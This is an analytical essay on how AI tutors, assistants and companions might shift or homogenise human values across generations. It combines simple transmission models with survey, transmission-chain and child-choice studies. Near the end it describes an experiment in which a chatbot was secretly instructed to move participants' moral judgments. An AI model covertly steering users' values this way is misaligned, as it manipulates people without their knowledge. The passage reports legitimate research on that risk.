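The variety of values follows a different rule from the average. Every child receives the same contribution from the AI and the same contribution from the population average, so neither can make one child differ from another. What makes a child unusual is an unusual parent, with weight *h*, or the noise. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, changes like this:

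new variance = *h*² × old variance + noise variance

The variance settles at the noise variance divided by (1 − *h*²). Lowering *h* from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it by about 11%, from 1.33 to 1.19 times the noise variance.

In this model, an AI therefore reduces variety only if it takes weight from parents. If it takes weight from the wider society, with *h* unchanged, it pulls the average just as hard but variety stays the same. With *h* at 0.4, 84% of the eventual fall in variety happens in the first generation, long before the average has moved most of the way to the AI. If an AI did displace parents, people who study values might see children growing more alike before they saw a large change in what the average child believed.

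An 11% loss is probably too high for most values, since it assumes that parents start with a weight of 0.5. Tamariz and colleagues predicted Australian students' views from those of their parents and friends together. The coefficients for religiosity were 0.52 for parents and 0.27 for friends, while for politics they were 0.31 and 0.30. So 0.5 is reasonable for religion, although some of the resemblance comes from genes and from students choosing like-minded friends. If parents start with a weight of 0.2 and lose half of it, the variance falls by only 3%. The loss is also smaller if *h* applies to the average of two parents whose values are unrelated. In that case, the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the variance by 5% rather than 11%.

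The noise term in the model may matter more than any of this. It represents experiences that differ from child to child and keep a population varied, such as time with an eccentric uncle, a novel found in a holiday cottage or a year abroad. If children spent some of that time with the same AI instead, and the standard deviation of the noise fell by a tenth, the lasting variance would fall by 19%, even if parents had as much influence as before.

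### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Parents pass on their values inaccurately. One mother who means to teach respect may teach fear instead, and another may teach very little. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across a million families, they shift the population average by only about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001.

Now suppose that every family uses one AI with a weight of 0.1, and that its developer has made it 0.2 too dismissive of elders. The average moves by 0.02, twenty times as much. The AI's error is a fifth of the size of a typical family's and its weight is small, but the error is the same in every home. If nobody corrects it, it also moves the next generation in the same direction, and after five generations the population has moved by about 0.08. Each new generation of parents, by contrast, makes new mistakes that are as likely to undo the old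 ones as to add to them. An AI can therefore be more accurate than nearly every parent and still move the average more than the parents' errors do.

*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) applies the concept of effective population size to culture. A population's effective size is the size of an idealised population, in which everyone copies at random, that would drift at the same rate. If only some people serve as role models in each generation, the effective size equals the number of role models. A thousand people who learn from ten drift like a population of ten, and the town where all 200 children copied one adult has an effective size of 1. If children learned from their parents as well as an AI, the effective size would not fall so far, because only part of each child's values would come from a single source.

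The effective size can also differ between traits within the same population. If teenagers ask a chatbot about sex but not about religion, their sexual ethics would be more exposed to its errors than their religious beliefs.

Even a brief drop in population can reduce cultural variety for generations. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a population of 1,000 that fell to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered has an effective size of about 92. With one innovation for every ten learners, that population would hold about 41 variants of a trait, compared with 223 in a population that had stayed at 500. They add that culture may recover much faster than genes do, which seems likely because people can go back to old books, while a lost gene leaves no equivalent.

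One advantage of shared errors is that a developer can correct one for everybody with a single update, which nobody can do for a million families. But somebody first has to notice a shift of 0.02, and the developer has to agree that it is an error.

### An AI that is a generation behind

The AI described so far pulls people towards a fixed position. AI could also slow changes in people's values, because a language model learns from older text and may repeat values that the population is already leaving behind.

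Suppose the AI's position is always the population average from one generation before the parents, roughly what the children's grandparents believed. Suppose also that without the AI, the average would move by *g* in each generation. With the AI it settles into a slower steady movement, *r*. Each new generation ends up 2*r* ahead of the AI, which pulls it back with weight *a*. The human sources pull it forward, because on their own they would have taken it *g* − *r* further, and they have weight 1 − *a*. The two pulls balance when (1 − *a*)(*g* − *r*) = 2*ar*, which gives

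*r* = *g*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*)

When *a* is 0.2, the population moves at two thirds of its former speed. For example, British support for teaching children imagination rose by 19 percentage points in about one generation, and at two thirds of that speed it would have risen by about 13.

The slowdown depends on what causes the movement. The formula applies when new ideas reach children only through people. If the cause is a change of circumstances that affects all children directly, such as wage jobs in town, the steady speed is *g*/(1 + *a*), or 83% of *g* when *a* is 0.2. If the developer never updated the AI's position, the average would stop moving once it was *g*(1 − *a*)/*a* ahead of the AI, which is four generations' worth of movement for the same *a*.

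Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, quoted by Hewlett and colleagues, described a human version of this. They said a society in which both parents and elders matter will be more conservative and less varied than one in which elders have less influence. They also pointed out that grandparents may not be alive to exert that influence. An AI that had absorbed the grandparents' opinions would not have that limitation.

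### High fidelity need not mean fast drift

Knowing how faithfully children copy an AI is therefore not enough to predict how fast their society will change. If the AI's position equals the population average, children can copy it closely without moving the average. An AI with a weight of only 0.05 would move the average by 0.2 standard deviations in one generation if its position were four standard deviations from the average. Knowing how faithfully children copy their parents is not enough either, because the average moves by the same amount whether the AI takes its weight from parents or from the wider society.

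The table starts with a weight of 0.5 each for parents and society, and then gives an AI a weight of 0.1.

| The AI's position | Who loses the weight | Effect on the average | Effect on lasting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation away | Parents | Moves 0.1 in the first generation | Falls 11% |
| One standard deviation away | Wider society | Moves 0.1 in the first generation | None |
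| At the population average | Parents | None | Falls 11% |
| The same as each child's own parent | Wider society | None | Rises 17% |
| One generation behind the parents | Wider society | Existing movement slows by 18% | None |

In the fourth row, a personal AI has picked up a family's outlook and repeats it to the child. This has the same effect as giving the parent more weight, so it leaves the population more varied. The same product with the same weight could therefore make people more or less alike, depending on whether it gives everyone the same answer.

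### When the weights are not fixed

A model with three constant weights leaves out a lot, including the child's age. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, parents did 71% of the teaching that researchers observed with infants. In middle childhood, only 14% of children's observed social learning came from parents, according to Hewlett and colleagues, and in adolescence 38% came from adults outside the family. These are shares of learning episodes rather than channel weights, but they make it unlikely that any source has the same weight at six and at sixteen.

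A source's final weight is its weight at the time multiplied by the share of its influence that survives later learning. If a tutor has a weight of 0.3 when a child is six, and later influences replace half of what the child learned from it, its final weight is 0.15. A companion with a weight of 0.2 at sixteen could end up with a higher final weight. The formula leaves out the extra effect that early lessons may have by filtering what the child learns later.

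Asking people who influenced them is an unreliable way to find how much weight each influence had. Among the Chabu of Ethiopia, 80% of men mentioned their fathers when asked how they had learned to hunt with spears, while 14% of adolescent boys named their fathers when asked whom they preferred to hunt with. The questions differ, but Hewlett and colleagues suspect that the men's answers partly reflect who is supposed to teach a boy.

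Weights also differ between families, so comparing families that use the AI with those that don't can understate its effect. Suppose that every child gives the population average a weight of 0.3. Half of the families give the AI 0.3 and the parents 0.4, while the other half never use the AI and give the parents 0.7. After five generations, the users have closed 67% of the original gap to the AI. The abstainers have closed 24% of it, because the population average they learn from includes the users. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that the AI had moved its users by 43% of the gap, rather than 67%. Uneven use would also temporarily split the population into two groups, adding variety that a model with equal weights would miss.

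Families may also resist the AI's influence. Bisin and Verdier point out that in the baseline yes-or-no model, the trait that parents pass on less effectively always disappears, yet Basques, Quebecois and Orthodox Jews in New York have kept their ways despite predictions that they would assimilate. Bisin and Verdier favour the explanation that minority parents put more effort into teaching their children. If parents responded to an unwelcome AI in the same way, and their extra weight came from the AI's share, they would slow the movement towards *m*, but would stop it only if the AI's weight fell to zero. If the extra weight came from the wider society's share instead, the population would stay more varied, but its average would approach *m* as fast as before.

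### Several AIs, and sources that interact

People don't all use the same AI. If five systems had equal shares of users and independent errors of the same typical size, the typical shift in the average would fall from 0.02 with one system to 0.009. Matching the 0.001 shift from a million independent families would take 400 such systems. But developers train their systems on much of the same text, so the errors are unlikely to be completely independent. If half of the variance in the errors were common to all five systems, the typical shift would be about 0.015, and adding more systems could never bring it below 0.014. The number of companies in the market is therefore a poor guide to how well their errors cancel, because that also depends on how much the errors have in common.

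If each country had its own AI, people within each country might become more alike while the countries grew apart. Deffner and colleagues found that when a few people move between two otherwise isolated populations, both become much more varied, and that further movement adds little. So modest contact between countries with different AIs might preserve a good deal of variety within each, provided that newcomers kept their values long enough for others to learn from them.

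Finally, the model adds the sources together, which assumes that a child's response to the AI doesn't depend on what the parents think. Human data give this some support. Tamariz and colleagues sorted 582 Australian students by whether their parents and their friends were environmentalists. Of those with neither, 38% were environmentalists themselves, compared with 51% of those with parents only, 54% with friends only and 71% with both. Simple addition predicts 67% for the last group (38 + 13 + 16), which is close. But the groups held between 119 and 185 students, too few to rule out an interaction of ten percentage points in either direction.

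An AI might fit this pattern less well than friends do, because a girl can close an app that contradicts her mother more easily than she can dismiss all her friends. If children learned from the AI only when their parents already leaned towards its views, those families would move towards *m* and the rest would stay where they were. The average would then move less than the formula predicts, and the gap between the two groups of families would grow.

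## What AI systems pass on, and how it differs from what people hold

The calculations so far have used invented positions for the AI. To find real ones, researchers give AI models survey questions and compare their answers with people's. An AI can misreport a culture in four ways. Its average answer may differ from the population's, for instance by putting less weight on respect for elders. Its answers may show too little spread, making people or societies look more alike than they are. Its answers may be out of date, matching the population of some earlier year. And when it retells what somebody else wrote, it may change the message a little each time.

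Some of these studies record a model's own answers, while others test how well it predicts the answers of a named population. A model might predict correctly that most Nigerians want children to obey their parents, yet advise a Nigerian teenager to do as she likes. She learns from the advice, so a model that predicts her country's values accurately can still pass on different ones.

### The wrong average

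Early studies compared AI models' answers with the values of whole countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put questions from the 2023–24 European Social Survey to ten AI models and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Each person got a score from 0 to 1 for closeness to each model. Swedes scored about 0.09 higher than Bulgarians on average, which is nearly one answer closer on a question with ten possible answers. People who were richer, better educated and less religious also scored higher, and Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims.

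The scores are better for comparing groups of people than for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

Age matters most for drift. On average, the models were furthest from the youngest and oldest people, but the pattern differed considerably between models, so whether an AI is closer to a younger or an older person depends on which AI they use. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, the country a person lived in explained much less of the variation for most models, so some of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria probably reflects opinions on particular issues rather than values.

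A model's survey answers may also differ from the advice it gives people. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and authority at work, framed for users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with each country's answers to related World Values Survey questions. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more individualist for Nigeria. The gap was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers would predict.

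The size of these gaps is hard to trust, because each is the difference between a rating of a piece of prose and a survey average, and for arranged marriage the survey question was about divorce. The differences between countries are more informative. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey responses, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. If the advice varied too little between countries, it would be less individualist than Japan's survey score and more individualist than Nigeria's, regardless of what the models had learned about either country.

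### Too little spread

Measuring spread directly requires answers to the same questions from many places. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They rated 150 scenarios, each of which placed an everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. Four language models estimated each society's average ratings. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did.

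The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. They did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. None of them reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

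Given such weak knowledge, cautious estimates are reasonable. To minimise squared error, a forecaster should give the estimates a spread equal to the real spread multiplied by their correlation with the truth, so a correlation of 0.3 calls for about 30% of the real spread. The models' estimates had 43 to 49%, so by this standard they separated the societies too much. Even so, a user in Riyadh gets an answer that would fit Algiers about as well.

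When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so American users may be learning from a distorted picture of their own country.

Models also make individuals look too similar. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction, which is not a value. Within income groups, the standard deviation of the predictions was 24 to 60% smaller than that of the real answers. The models reproduced the finding that life satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people. Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because no profile contains everything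 that makes one person more satisfied than another. It becomes an error when someone treats the predictions as if they were real people's answers.

*Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models can approximate people's average survey answers while getting the distribution wrong, and that asking a model to reason before it answers narrows the distribution further. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) objects to comparing answers one question at a time, because people's answers to different questions are correlated. A model could match the average on every question and still combine views that few people hold together.

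This sameness extends to what people write with AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) summarises research finding that AI assistance makes different authors' texts more alike, and that even light AI editing can alter a text's meaning and voice. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports on an opinion piece by the psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who call the wider trend "cultural homogenization". They argue that models favour Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives, and that people could come to think as well as write more alike. The evidence is stronger for writing than for thinking, since two people can send the same letter of condolence and still disagree about what the living owe the dead.

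### The wrong date

Because models learn from older text, they may describe a country as it used to be. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested this with 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. An earlier comparison, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), found that in the five countries where models' answers already matched the survey well, they matched its newest wave best, but it did not test whether models can accurately describe how a country has changed.

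Daryani and colleagues placed each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (tolerance, political participation and quality of life). They asked four models how a country's people would answer the ten questions used to make the map, and plotted the models' results alongside the real results. Only some prompts named a year.

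When given no year, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed positions. That is fairly accurate, since the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The error varied by country, from 0.09 units for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The models kept most of the spread between countries, although Claude compressed both axes somewhat and Qwen compressed one.

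This seems to contradict the study of everyday norms, where the spread fell by half. The most likely explanation is the difference in subject matter. People have written about national differences in religion and gender roles for decades, but much less about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. Wightman and colleagues also warn that models' training data probably included the World Values Survey's questions and published results.

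Daryani and colleagues compared the models' answers with every earlier wave of the survey to see which period they matched best. In the 36 countries that had changed measurably, the best-matching wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. The latest wave was already several years old in most countries, so the models could be further behind today's population than these figures suggest.

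These figures may also overstate the lag. The method can show that a model is behind the latest survey but never that it is ahead, so even random errors would look like a lag. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression, the direction most countries had been moving, whereas an outdated model should err the other way. On the other axis, however, three models placed countries too close to tradition, as we would expect if they were outdated. Even a seven-year lag is much shorter than the full generation assumed earlier, so an AI with this lag would slow change less.

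The models were worse at reproducing how values changed over time. In ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, values had moved steadily in one direction. For a typical country in this group, Claude reproduced 45% of the movement, Gemini 56%, GPT 58% and Qwen 68%. In four countries where values had barely changed, all the models showed more movement than the surveys did. Including the year of the latest survey in the prompt did not bring the models' answers closer to that survey's results.

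The models usually got the broad direction of change right, but nearly every country in the sample had become more secular and more focused on self-expression, so a model could do well just by showing every country modernising. Daryani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling each model's movements between periods, for example by comparing its change for 2005–2012 with a country's real change in 2012–2017. If a model captures when a country changed, shuffling should make the fit worse. It did for Gemini and, barely, for Claude, but not for GPT or Qwen in the main test. Only Gemini's result held up in every version of the test.

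The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. In Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. Across these six countries, the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases, counting a success as a sharp turn at the right time that covered at least half the real distance. At Zimbabwe's turning point in 2012, Claude reversed direction almost exactly but covered only 19% of the real distance.

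Suppose a woman in one of these countries asks an AI how values there have changed. If its account resembles these survey answers, she will probably hear about steady modernisation and little or nothing about the later reversal. She could then believe that nobody can stop the change, even though people in her country have already partly reversed it.

### Changes at each retelling

An AI intermediary can also change a message while passing it on. Psychologists study such changes with a transmission chain, a controlled version of the telephone game. The first participant reads a text and retells it, the second reads only that retelling and retells it in turn, and so on. A bias too small to notice in one retelling can become obvious after twenty.

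In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025) summarise an early use of this method with AI, which they first reported in 2023. They gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier experiments with people. Like people, it tended to keep content that was negative, social or threatening, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that described biologically impossible things. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) followed whole texts through chains of models and found that the texts' properties moved towards particular levels, with a stronger effect on toxicity than on length.

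In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. At every step the model received the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. A final step rewrote the text for a human reader.

One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, of which about nine survived on average, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, but quotations and phrases such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few retellings. This left a story of about 50 words with few signs of who had said what or how sure they were.

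Other texts lost what made them distinctive. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to dogmatic, ended up sounding about equally confident. A passage giving three views on data privacy kept fewer than one on average, and its language shifted from what different people think to frameworks and numbered points. When several arguments about a policy appeared in one text, the more persuasive ones survived better, largely regardless of which side they supported.

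The results on emotion are the most relevant to values. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different emotion. After 100 retellings, anger, anxiety and joy were still the main emotion in 89 to 96% of their chains. Disgust, which in this post meant moral condemnation, survived in only 4%, and most of the other disgust chains read as hopeful. The final rewrite for a human reader softened other negative emotions too. Anxiety, for example, fell from 96% of its chains to 27%.

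A phone that rewrites a grandmother's message can drop her reproach, and it might also turn her anger into encouragement. The experiment did not test the effect of rewriting an original message just once, but the size of that last change suggests that one rewrite might be enough.

Around 200 people then took part in each reader test, seeing either the original texts or the final ones. Those who read the retold library story answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. Readers nevertheless found the retold sweetener texts more credible. Retelling did not change people's support for the library plan, but it did affect one moral judgment, making readers of the privacy passage slightly less critical of organisations that failed to balance the competing concerns.

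The instruction to share the important parts encourages models to cut material, and few real messages pass through 100 models. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran no human chains for comparison, so we cannot tell from their study whether people would have done better. The next model may also have different biases. ChatGPT-3 favoured negative content, while Gemini softened negative emotions. This may be because the experiments measured different things, but developers may also have trained the later model to be more cheerful.

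### Where long chains end up

The sweetener texts became more alike as they were passed on. The psychologists Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain conditions, a chain's end point doesn't depend on its starting point. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explains that the proof concerns Bayesian learners, who start with some assumptions and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. If each one learns from the previous learner's behaviour, the chain converges on the learners' prior, which is what they assume before seeing any evidence.

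Suppose a girl is working out whether her family has a rule that people stand when an elder enters. Her prior probability that it does is 30%. In families with the rule, people stand 80% of the time, and in other families 20% of the time. She sees one elder come in, and her parents stand. Her probability rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If they had stayed seated, it would have fallen to 10%. She then adopts the rule with the probability she has reached; that is, she samples from her beliefs. Later her child learns from her in the same way.

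If every family starts with the rule, 0.8 × 63% + 0.2 × 10%, or 52%, of the next generation adopt it. The share then falls to 37%, 32% and finally 30%, which is the prior. If no family starts with the rule, the share rises to 30%. In both cases it stops there because the behaviour children see then matches the mix they expected from their prior, so on average it gives them no reason to change.

More evidence slows this down but doesn't change the end point. If each child sees five elders arrive rather than one, the share falls to 52% in five generations instead of one.

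The proof assumes that learners share a prior, learn only from the previous learner, and choose each answer with the probability they assign to it. If the children in the example always chose the answer they thought more likely, the share would settle at 50%. Guo and colleagues cite later work in which learners who do not follow Bayes' rule behave in broadly similar ways, but the proof does not guarantee the exact result for them.

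A chain of copies of one AI model comes closest to these conditions. The copies share built-in tendencies, which act as the prior, and each receives only the previous copy's text. Training each new model on its predecessor's output creates a similar chain. The sweetener experiment fits the pattern, although texts that began more assertive still ended slightly more assertive. But a model that retells a passage has the whole text and could copy it. It does not have to infer a hidden rule from a few observations, so the proof does not strictly apply.

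Chains that mix people and AI break the assumption that all learners share the same prior. Suppose every second learner in the example is an AI with a prior of 10%. The share who hold the rule then settles at 24% among the people and 12% among the AIs. People end up below their own prior because everything they learn has passed through an AI. Real children also have other sources and can see how a rule works out. If standing up for elders brought visible benefits, each generation would have fresh evidence for the rule, and it could stay more common than the prior implies.

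### Simulated people

Researchers cannot wait ten generations to see where a real chain ends, but they could try to simulate one with AI agents, models that play the part of individuals. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether such agents express the values they are assigned. They built about 1,200 personas from World Values Survey respondents and gave each one a position on the two axes that Daryani and colleagues used. The personas then talked in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept a memory of earlier conversations. Another AI model judged which values they expressed.

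Fewer than half of each model's personas clearly expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations: 44% for GPT-4o, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for Gemma, a smaller model. Only 2 to 6% drifted over the rest of their conversations, depending on the model.

Personas with a persuasive style of arguing were much more likely to fail. In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, religion and occupation. The share that expressed their assigned values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. A model's associations with an elderly farmer, for example, may have overridden the values the researchers assigned to that persona.

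Comparing only the assigned values with the final ones would overstate the drift caused by conversation. Among Gemma's personas, the share with traditional values and a focus on security rose from 10% to 39%, while the share with moderate positions on both axes fell from 20% to 7%. But most of these personas had missed their assigned values before conversation had much chance to change them. The AI judge may also have overstated the focus on security, since people who discuss unemployment benefits or farm prices will talk about economic security whatever their values. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate for reasons like this.

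The low rate of drift doesn't make the simulation more credible either. Agents may stay the same because the model keeps returning to its usual way of talking, and that is poor evidence of how readily people would change. Researchers who simulate drift should at least take a baseline score before the agents interact and run a control group of agents that never interact. Even then, a simulated population that has lost most of its moderates before the first conversation cannot show how moderates would respond to an AI.

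## What happens when people learn from AI tutors, companions and writing tools

Surveys and experiments with real people are better evidence than those with simulated people. For an AI to shift a generation's values, children would have to consult it about more than homework and trust what it told them. Their views would then have to change, and the change would have to last through years of contact with parents, friends and teachers. Researchers have studied the early steps more closely than the last one, and have mostly studied different steps in different groups of people.

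### Who uses AI, and for what

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which companies market mainly as a tool for tasks. 8% had used an AI companion such as Character.AI, which companies market as a source of friendship or emotional support. In the four weeks before the survey, 65% had used an assistant and 4% a companion. About 16% of all the children used one or the other every day.

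These labels are a poor guide to what children do with the products. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, and 46% (more than a third of all the children surveyed) had asked one for personal advice, such as about their health or what to do in a situation. Companion users were less likely to ask their companion for advice (28%) and more likely to chat about their interests, role-play or flirt with it, although these figures come from only 77 children. So if AI gives children moral guidance, most of it probably comes from general-purpose assistants.

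Older teenagers asked for advice more often than younger children did, while children aged 10 to 12 were more likely to "hang out" with an AI or chat about things they liked. The same product can therefore resemble a friend to a younger child and a teacher to an older teenager. Parents often don't know that their child has used a companion, so they can't challenge the advice it gives. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion were aware of it, compared with 85% for assistants.

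Herbert and colleagues recruited the children through their parents from online panels and relied on the children's own answers. Some children may have hidden their use of companions, so 8% could be too low.

Newer figures suggest that general use is similar in other rich countries. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), British children are well ahead of adults in chatbot use. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily and 9% have used one for company or someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) collects Irish and American figures. In a 2025 survey cited in *72% of Teen AI Chatbot Users Risk Mistaking Algorithms for Friends* (2026), 72% of American teenagers had used chatbots as companions, which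 looks very different from the other figures.

| Who | What the survey counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 10 to 17 | Ever used an assistant | 78% | Herbert and colleagues |
| Australia, 10 to 17 | Ever used a product sold as a companion | 8% | Herbert and colleagues |
| UK children | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 81% | Telecompaper |
| UK adults | Used a chatbot in the past six months | 64% | Telecompaper |
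| Ireland, 8 to 12 | Use chatbots | 55% | Children of the Digital Age |
| Ireland, 12 to 15 | Use chatbots | 76% | Children of the Digital Age |
| US, 13 to 17 | Get news from chatbots | About 20% | Children of the Digital Age |
| US teenagers | Used a chatbot as a companion | 72% | *72% of Teen AI Chatbot Users Risk Mistaking Algorithms for Friends* |

The 72% and the 8% are compatible because the first counts a way of using any chatbot and the second counts a type of product. Accounts of the British survey differ on whether the 81% refers to children aged 8 to 17 or 11 to 17. None of these figures is a channel weight, because a child who checks spelling with a chatbot every day may learn less from it about how to live than one who asks it once whether to forgive a parent.

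### Whom children would rather ask

Kim Astor, Katja Kallin, Adam Ström and Gustaf Gredebäck tested whether children would choose an AI over someone they love, which usage alone doesn't show. They ran the experiment in Uppsala, Sweden, and published the results in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Seventy children, half of them six years old and half eight, heard 21 questions. For each one, they chose whether to ask their mother or father, who was waiting in another room with a phone, or ChatGPT, which spoke to them from an iPad. Only the one they picked answered.

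Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon. Seven were about the child's own life, such as his or her first word. The other seven were about other people, such as what it means if somebody keeps looking at you without speaking. Astor and colleagues scored each set from −7 (the child always chose the parent) to +7 (the child always chose the AI).

| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
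|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 |

Assuming each choice scored one point, the children took about five of the seven questions about other people to the AI. Six-year-olds took it about two in seven of the questions about themselves, and eight-year-olds took it fewer. The researchers had expected children to prefer parents for personal questions and the AI for facts, but had made no prediction for questions about other people. Scores for facts and for other people did not differ significantly. The children's choices suggest that they treated a question about a classmate's silence as something they could look up.

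Explanations of other people's behaviour easily carry values. Suppose a boy interrupts his grandfather, who goes quiet, and the boy asks why. He might be told that his grandfather felt slighted and deserves an apology, or that some people find lively conversation hard. Both answers explain the silence, but only the first teaches deference. However, the questions SmarterArticles describes were about what someone's behaviour meant, not what the child should do, and children might ask a parent about the latter.

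Most of the children said the AI could make mistakes (82% overall and 94% of eight-year-olds). Yet only one eight-year-old in 35 thought their parent knew more than the AI. One child said the AI knew more about everything, but Mum knew more about the child.

The scores have several limitations. The children came from one Swedish university city and used only one AI. They chatted with it for about five minutes beforehand, and it had access to their names and interests, so some of them may have picked it because it was new and fun. The researchers tested the two age groups in separate waves, which makes the difference between six- and eight-year-olds less certain. They also did not ask the children to explain their choices.

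*Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment in which 30 children aged five and six could learn about obscure animals from either a person or an Amazon Echo, a voice-operated speaker. The children preferred to learn from the speaker but did not trust it more than the person. The Uppsala scores measure whom children asked, which is only a rough guide to what they believed afterwards.

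Psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman have run studies with thousands of children. They write in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026) that by the age of seven, children often prefer technology to friends, teachers and other adults as a source of science facts, current events and even predictions about the future.

Another of their findings is closer to values. They showed people aged four and over how a tracking device works and asked whether it was acceptable to track someone else's belongings. Adults objected, often on moral grounds, and some called it an invasion of privacy. Children under about eleven thought almost entirely about how useful the device would be for finding lost things. When personal information reached the wrong people, the children often blamed the person who had put it online.

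A comparison of children and adults at one time can't separate the effect of being young from the effect of being born in 2018, so it doesn't show that today's children are growing up without a sense of privacy. These children may come to share the adults' objections when they are older, as the sharp change around eleven suggests, or they may remain partly indifferent. Researchers would need to survey the same generation later to find out.

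### Five minutes of moral argument

The evidence on whether people change their views after asking an AI comes from adults. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. The participants read eight scenarios, including one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs badly and another in which a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. For each one, they rated the scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again.

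For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. For the other four scenarios, a second chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

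| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (the same 47) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues also express the changes as Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by a standard deviation. It ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversations and was above 1 two weeks later. Psychologists usually consider 0.8 large. The raw changes seem less dramatic, since the chatbot's case for leniency moved people by about half a point on a nine-point scale.

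Part of this could be a statistical artefact. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a less extreme one the next, even without a chatbot. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, that change could look like persuasion. The steady average for the other scenarios doesn't exclude this, because changes in high and low ratings can cancel out. If a person's ratings of 3 and 8 moved to 4 and 7, their average would still be 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. The most convincing check would compare how much equally high ratings changed after an argument and after a conversation about cats.

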